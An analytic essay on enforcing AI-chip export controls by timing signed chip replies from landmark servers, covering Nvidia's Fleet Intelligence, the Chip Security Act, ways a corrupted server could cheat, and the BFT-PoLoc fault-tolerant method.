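A government agency, a chip maker or a trade association could afford a worldwide network of a few dozen servers. Who runs the servers matters more than who pays for them, because the server's record is the only evidence of how long a reply took. The chip signs the random number it receives, but the signature is the same whether the reply arrives after 1 ms or after 100 ms.

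Running the network takes four jobs, which different organisations can do. The owner buys the server, chooses its software and controls the key that signs its readings. The host supplies the building, the power and the network connection, so its staff can physically reach the machine. A record keeper stores the readings together with the chip registry. Somebody also has to act when a chip misses its time limit, by questioning the chip's owner, sending an inspector, refusing the next licence or going to court.

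### What Nvidia runs now

Nvidia does most of these jobs for its own chips. Its software times them against the company's servers. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that this is about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would work against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

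Installing Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, was optional for everyone until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced a requirement for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about a sixth of the number of H200s that CNA's sources said were in storage in Hong Kong. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* points out that the requirement applies only to overseas providers that specialise in AI computing. It does not apply to a bank or university that runs its own chips, and it might not have applied to the South-East Asian company in the US replica case, which allegedly claimed to be the servers' user.

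Nvidia's announcement omits the servers' locations, their number and any accuracy figure. It also gives no start date or method for the location checks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and no penalty for a provider that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Without the server locations, nobody outside Nvidia can calculate the border distance B, which is needed to tell whether a 5 ms reply shows that a chip is on the permitted side of the border.

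The technical documents describe the identity check much more fully than the location check. In a May 2026 post, Nvidia says that an open-source program on the host computer reads the chip's condition and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's attestation service also checks the chip's signed firmware report, daily or on demand. This works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which leaves out the H100 and H200. In the program's manual, Nvidia's *Usage*, location is an optional "compute zone" label that the operator types in and can later overwrite or clear. One command unenrols a machine, which then sends Nvidia nothing. Version 1.5 also measures the delay between the program and Nvidia's servers, but Nvidia's *Release Notes* give the purpose as monitoring performance.

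Nvidia may be withholding details to avoid helping smugglers. Secrecy does help protect a location estimate learned from typical delays. But a distance limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum holds even if a smuggler knows exactly where the server is, so a regulator could publish the sites and limits and let anyone check the arithmetic. However, publishing the sites would make them easier to attack, which matters for the reasons given below.

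### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It gives the Secretary of Commerce one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count.

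The duty therefore falls on the Commerce Department and, through its rules, on whoever exports or transfers the chips. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, interprets the act as letting the department choose among the mechanisms. If that is right, a rule requiring only audits, with no timing servers, could satisfy the act. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre, found in September that signals from the chips would be the cheapest option. Infobae adds that MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade.

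The committee's text may favour Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, because it requires the Commerce Department to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. On that date, Fleet Intelligence will be running on more than 100,000 chips, and no independent network of landmark servers will exist. Unless Commerce sets its own standard in the rule, it could adopt the tool as it stands, with Nvidia's servers and level of accuracy.

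The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

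*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the act by 11 November 2026. Eastland reported in early December that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, had agreed to its inclusion in the final bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released or passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century. If the act becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline, Commerce will have until December 2027 to write its requirement. The act would let officials find a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

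### China's objection and Nvidia's reply

China's top cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States back-door access to secure systems, TRT World reports. Nvidia denies this, and states in its post on the original opt-in service that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors. The software can only observe, so Nvidia could not use it to switch off a smuggled chip found in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

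Nvidia's reply does not fully answer the objection, because a chip with no tracking hardware can still reveal its location through software that the customer installs. The published source code shows what the program on the host computer sends, but not what Nvidia's servers do with it, and Nvidia does not publish the chip's firmware. The program also sends much more than a location check needs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* divides the data into a description of each machine, collected once or when it changes, and a recurring stream of measurements. Nvidia's May post lists power, temperature, errors and utilisation among the things monitored. A foreign government that obtained this data could see how hard a data centre was working and when.

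A timing check needs only the chip's identity, a random number, the signed reply and the time it took. A small separate program that did only this would be easier to defend in Kuala Lumpur, Riyadh or Beijing. Nvidia has a commercial reason to combine the location check with monitoring, since customers who want the monitoring will then install both.

Beijing's objection hardly affects the exclusion test, because the useful servers and the chips that must respond to them are all outside China. The objection matters for servers in Hong Kong and for any chips that BIS licenses for a particular site in China, because there the chip's owner and the server's host are both subject to the Chinese authorities.

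### The candidates and their interests

Nobody can run the checks without the chip maker. It issues the certificates, knows which serial numbers it sold to whom, and is the only party that can put fast reply code into the firmware. Nvidia also already has software on customers' machines. But it earns money from every chip it sells, wherever the chip ends up, and a limit that fails honest customers near a border would cost it sales. According to Infobae, in October 2026 Nvidia described the diversion uncovered by authorities and journalists as insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" next to the capacity China already has. One of its customers, Megaspeed of Singapore, is under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. Whatever the investigators conclude, few people would accept Nvidia's word alone on where such a customer's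 chips are.

The company has reasons to be strict, since Congress is watching and its new chief compliance officer will report to the board as well as the chief executive. But even an honest chip maker's servers would cover only its own products. AMD and other chip makers would each need their own network or have to send their customers' data to a competitor's servers.

BIS does not sell chips, and it decides which places are prohibited for which chip and can compare a reading with the licence. But it would be much less welcome as an owner of servers abroad. A data centre in Johor would have to open its firewall to a machine belonging to the US government, and Malaysia might well regard that machine as foreign surveillance. The November rules have already caused some resentment. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with its regional hub in Malaysia, told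 Martin that the rules risked "vilifying an entire region", because customers who had passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. He also said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it to get approval, so companies may be willing to use a check that visibly speeds up licences.

Accredited auditors or commercial geolocation firms could time every maker's chips on one network, and BIS could withdraw the accreditation of a firm that cheated or performed badly. The weak point is that if the chip's owner chooses and pays the firm, the firm that clears the most chips will win the most customers. BIS could avoid this by assigning the firms itself and paying them from a levy. At $25,000 a year per server, two servers in every hub would cost about $2 for each of a million exported chips.

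Accreditation would also have to test the method, since sellers of location technology do not always say what signal speed they assume. BIS could place a chip at a secret site, connect it through a fast private line and ask the firm to locate it. The firm would fail if its system estimated that the chip was closer to its server than it really was.

It would be safer to run the timing servers on whole physical machines, with their own timing hardware, in neutral data centres where many internet providers connect than on virtual machines rented from cloud companies. Renting would be quicker, since Amazon has data centres in Tokyo and Osaka, Microsoft has them in Seoul and Busan, and a regulator could rent a machine in any of these cities within the hour. But these companies own many of the chips that need checking, so none of them should host the only server that times its own chips. The host's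 software can also control a virtual machine's clock. Network delay only enlarges the circle around a server where the chip could be, but a slow clock shrinks it. A clock that runs at half speed, for example, records a 4 ms reply as 2 ms.

Host governments, unlike foreign operators, can enter a building by right. Malaysia already demands permits for exports of high-performance US chips, and Singapore is prosecuting its own case. A government might agree to host servers and share inspections in return for easier licences, since BIS weighs a country's cooperation on enforcement when it decides on applications. But governments also want data-centre investment, and may not look hard for smuggling in buildings they helped to attract. Governments would probably accept an international body more readily than either Washington or a neighbour. No existing body has the task, and the members of any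 body that took it on would first have to agree on a list of prohibited countries. The current list is American, and members could hardly agree on a shared one within the one year the act allows.

For these reasons, the best owners are at least two accredited operators that have no stake in chip sales and keep their servers in neutral data centres. The chip makers would supply keys and firmware, and Nvidia's own servers could provide an additional reading. Each operator would send its signed readings to BIS, which would act on them, and to the chip's owner, who could dispute them. The records should include the reply time and the server's position, not only a pass or fail, because the list of prohibited countries changes. If BIS added Cambodia to the list, it could check last week's reply times recorded in Bangkok against the new, shorter limit the same day.

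### What a dishonest server can do

A smuggler might bribe an operator's employee, steal a server's signing key or tamper with the machine. The simplest fraud is then to record a reply as faster than it was. For example, a chip in Shenzhen signs the challenge and its reply takes 30 ms, but the server records 1 ms. Nothing in the chip's signature shows that the recorded time is false.

A corrupted server can also cheat without falsifying its log, by giving the smuggler the random number a few seconds early. The chip signs the number in Shenzhen and sends the answer to a small computer beside the server, which returns it as soon as the official challenge goes out. The log then correctly records a valid reply within a fraction of a millisecond, and an investigator who examined the server's clock would find nothing wrong.

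A dishonest server can also report false delays to get an honest owner into trouble. This does much more damage if a slow reply shuts the chip down than if it only leads to questions. Systems that estimate a position from many servers are also vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2021 that manipulating about a third of the servers could shift the estimate by roughly 700 km.

One corrupt server is enough to defeat the exclusion test, so every added server raises the risk. Suppose each server has a 5% chance of being under a smuggler's control, independently of the others. If any one of three servers can clear a chip, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 14%, and with ten servers it is 40%. If two of three have to agree, the smuggler needs two corrupt servers, and the chance falls to 0.7%. This gain depends on the servers being independent. Two servers that share an operator, or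 run the same software with the same flaw, give little more protection than one.

The rule also applies when it takes several circles together to clear a chip. If up to k servers may be dishonest, every prohibited point must lie outside the circles of at least k + 1 servers. In the earlier example of a country 1,000 km wide, only the western server ruled out the land beyond the eastern border. If that server's report were false, the chip could be across the border even though the eastern server's report was true. Guarding against one dishonest server would therefore take a second server in the west and, for the same reason, a second in the east.

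### A method that tolerates some dishonest servers

In *BFT-PoLoc*, Sheng, Sevani and colleagues develop a similar idea for networks whose participants do not trust one another, such as blockchains. A machine claims a location, and servers within 2,000 km of that place time it with 20 signed messages each and keep the fastest reply.

The servers calibrate against one another in the usual way, and each draws a curve through the greatest distance for each delay. A server that claims to be farther away than it is would raise the curve. The method therefore drops the pairs with the highest ratio of distance to delay, and the fraction it drops equals the fraction of servers that might be lying. This can also remove honest pairs and leave the curve too low, so the method raises it again by a correction factor, which was 1.2 in simulation.

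With the curve, a server's reading gives a distance bound d. Suppose the server is c km from the claimed place. The machine's true position can differ from the claimed one by at most

R = √(d² − c² sin² α) − c cos α

in a direction at an angle α to the line that runs from the server out through the claimed place. If the server is 100 km from the claimed place and the bound is 150 km, the machine could be 50 km farther out along that line, 112 km to either side, or 250 km back in the direction of the server. The method calculates R for every server in every direction. In each direction it discards the smallest values, as many as there may be liars, and takes the smallest of the rest. The largest result over all directions is the uncertainty of the claimed location.

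The team tested the method in and around the United States. They ran 37 servers in cloud data centres, 34 of them in the United States, and timed 450 machines from the RIPE Atlas network. In the largest test, the 450 Atlas machines also acted as servers, and the uncertainty was under 100 km for about 45% of honest machines and under 1,000 km for about 95%. With only the team's 37 servers, the shares were about 25% and 85%. The researchers also had 206 machines in Canada, Mexico, Cuba and Puerto Rico claim to be in the mainland United States, and the uncertainty exceeded 1,000 km in every case. Rejecting any claim with an uncertainty above 1,000 km would therefore have caught all the false claims, but also rejected about 5% of the honest machines with 450 servers, or about 15% with 37.

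To allow for dishonest servers, the team discarded 2%, 5% or 10% of the readings, matching the share of servers assumed to be lying. More honest machines failed as that share rose. The team concludes that the method tolerates up to 2% of servers being dishonest, or nine out of 450, with an error rate of 12%. It could perhaps tolerate 10% if it ignored a 60-degree sector around the worst direction, but this would not help at a border, because the ignored sector may contain the prohibited country.

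The 2% figure also assumes that the dishonest servers are scattered at random, but a smuggler with a chip in China would attack the few that could make the chip appear to be in Seoul. The learned curve also remains vulnerable to a private line. When the team replaced the curve with a straight conversion at fibre speed, only about 67% of honest machines came in under 1,000 km. Still, discarding the most favourable readings carries over directly to the exclusion test, where the chip has to pass again after the regulator removes its best server.

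### How many servers are close enough to agree

A second server can confirm a pass only if it also satisfies the placement rule. The table shows which servers could do so around Seoul and in Hong Kong, if cables are 1.5 times as long as the straight-line distance.

| Chip's location | Territory to rule out | Processing time | Servers close enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangyo, south of Seoul | China | 1 ms | Central Seoul, Songdo, Suwon |
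| Daejeon | China | 1 ms | Daejeon, and barely Busan |
| Central Seoul | North Korea | 0.1 ms | Central Seoul, Gangnam |
| Central Seoul | North Korea | 0.2 ms | Only those within 2–6 km |
| Tseung Kwan O, Hong Kong | Shenzhen | 0.1 ms | Tseung Kwan O, Chai Wan, and barely Quarry Bay |
| Kwai Chung, Hong Kong | Shenzhen | 0.05 ms | Kwai Chung, Tsuen Wan |
| Kwai Chung, Hong Kong | Shenzhen | 0.1 ms | Only those within about 1 km |
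| Fo Tan, Hong Kong | Shenzhen | 0.1 ms | Same building or next door |

To rule out that a chip is in China, three operators could each run a server in a different city in the Seoul region. A chip in Pangyo would answer the servers in central Seoul, Songdo and Suwon in 1.3, 1.6 and 1.3 ms, within their limits of 2.3, 2.3 and 2.5 ms. If any two passes are enough to clear the chip, it can still be cleared when one server is offline or reports false delays. The Busan server only just reaches Daejeon, so Daejeon would need two servers of its own, run by different operators. South Korea would therefore need at least eight servers, instead of four with one per city, to ensure that no single server can clear a chip.

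If a regulator insisted on ruling out North Korea by timing as well, and processing took 0.2 ms, the servers would probably have to be in two of the few large data centres in the chip's own part of Seoul.

In Hong Kong, the servers may be too close together to be independent. If processing takes 0.1 ms, two operators in Fo Tan would practically have to share a building, where one landlord supplies the power and one technician might have access to both machines. One dishonest person could then make the two readings agree.

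Using two independent operators, in buildings with different landlords, would protect the check from a bribed employee. It would not protect it from the Chinese state, which has jurisdiction over all of Hong Kong and can enter both buildings. For a licensed site in Kwai Chung, a regulator would do better to use the servers to prompt inspections than to treat their readings as proof of where the chips are.

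### Servers that time each other

Landmark servers can also check one another. Suppose a trusted person has confirmed the position of server A, and A times a challenge to server B. The reply time sets a maximum distance between A and B. If B then times a chip, the chip can be no farther from A than that distance plus the maximum distance between B and the chip. When the sum is less than A's distance from the border, the chip is outside prohibited territory, even if somebody has secretly moved B.

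Suppose server A is in central Seoul and server B is in Suwon, 35 km away. With 52 km of cable between them and 0.05 ms for equipment, B answers A in 0.57 ms, so B must be within 86 km of A. China is 350 km from A, so B is at least 264 km from China, even if it is not really in Suwon. A chip that answers B within 1.76 ms is therefore outside China. A chip in Suwon that needs 1 ms of processing can easily answer in that time.

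The same calculation works for only part of Hong Kong. A server in Tseung Kwan O, 4 km from Chai Wan, might answer the Chai Wan server in 0.07 ms, which would put it within 10.5 km. That leaves 21.5 km of the 32 km between Chai Wan and Shenzhen, enough to place a chip in Hong Kong if it needs 0.1 ms of processing and is up to 4 km of cable from the Tseung Kwan O server. A server in Kwai Chung is 23 km of cable from Chai Wan and needs at least 0.23 ms to answer, so the timing alone would not rule out that it was 35 km away, in Shenzhen. The operators could tell that someone had moved it only if it were on a fixed line whose delay they knew precisely.

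Having servers time each other also exposes a bad clock. A round trip between two servers covers the same two legs whichever server starts it, so both should record about the same fastest time. If one server's clock ran at half speed, it would record 0.29 ms between Suwon and Seoul where the other recorded 0.57 ms.

A network need not time every pair of servers. *BFT-PoLoc* estimates the missing delays from the measured ones, assuming that delays between servers at real places roughly fit a map, and flags servers whose delays do not fit. In tests with 100 servers, of which 10% to 40% were dishonest, flagging was more accurate when the team measured more pairs and when fewer servers were dishonest. Two or three servers in a city give too few pairs for this method, so it would have to include servers in the nearest cities.

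None of these checks catches a server that reports accurate times for other servers but false times for one customer's chips. A regulator could still notice a discrepancy between operators' records. If one buyer's chips in Pangyo regularly passed at one operator's server but always took 8 ms or more at another operator's server in the same district, BIS would have good reason to ask the South Korean authorities to visit the data centre and examine the first operator's server.
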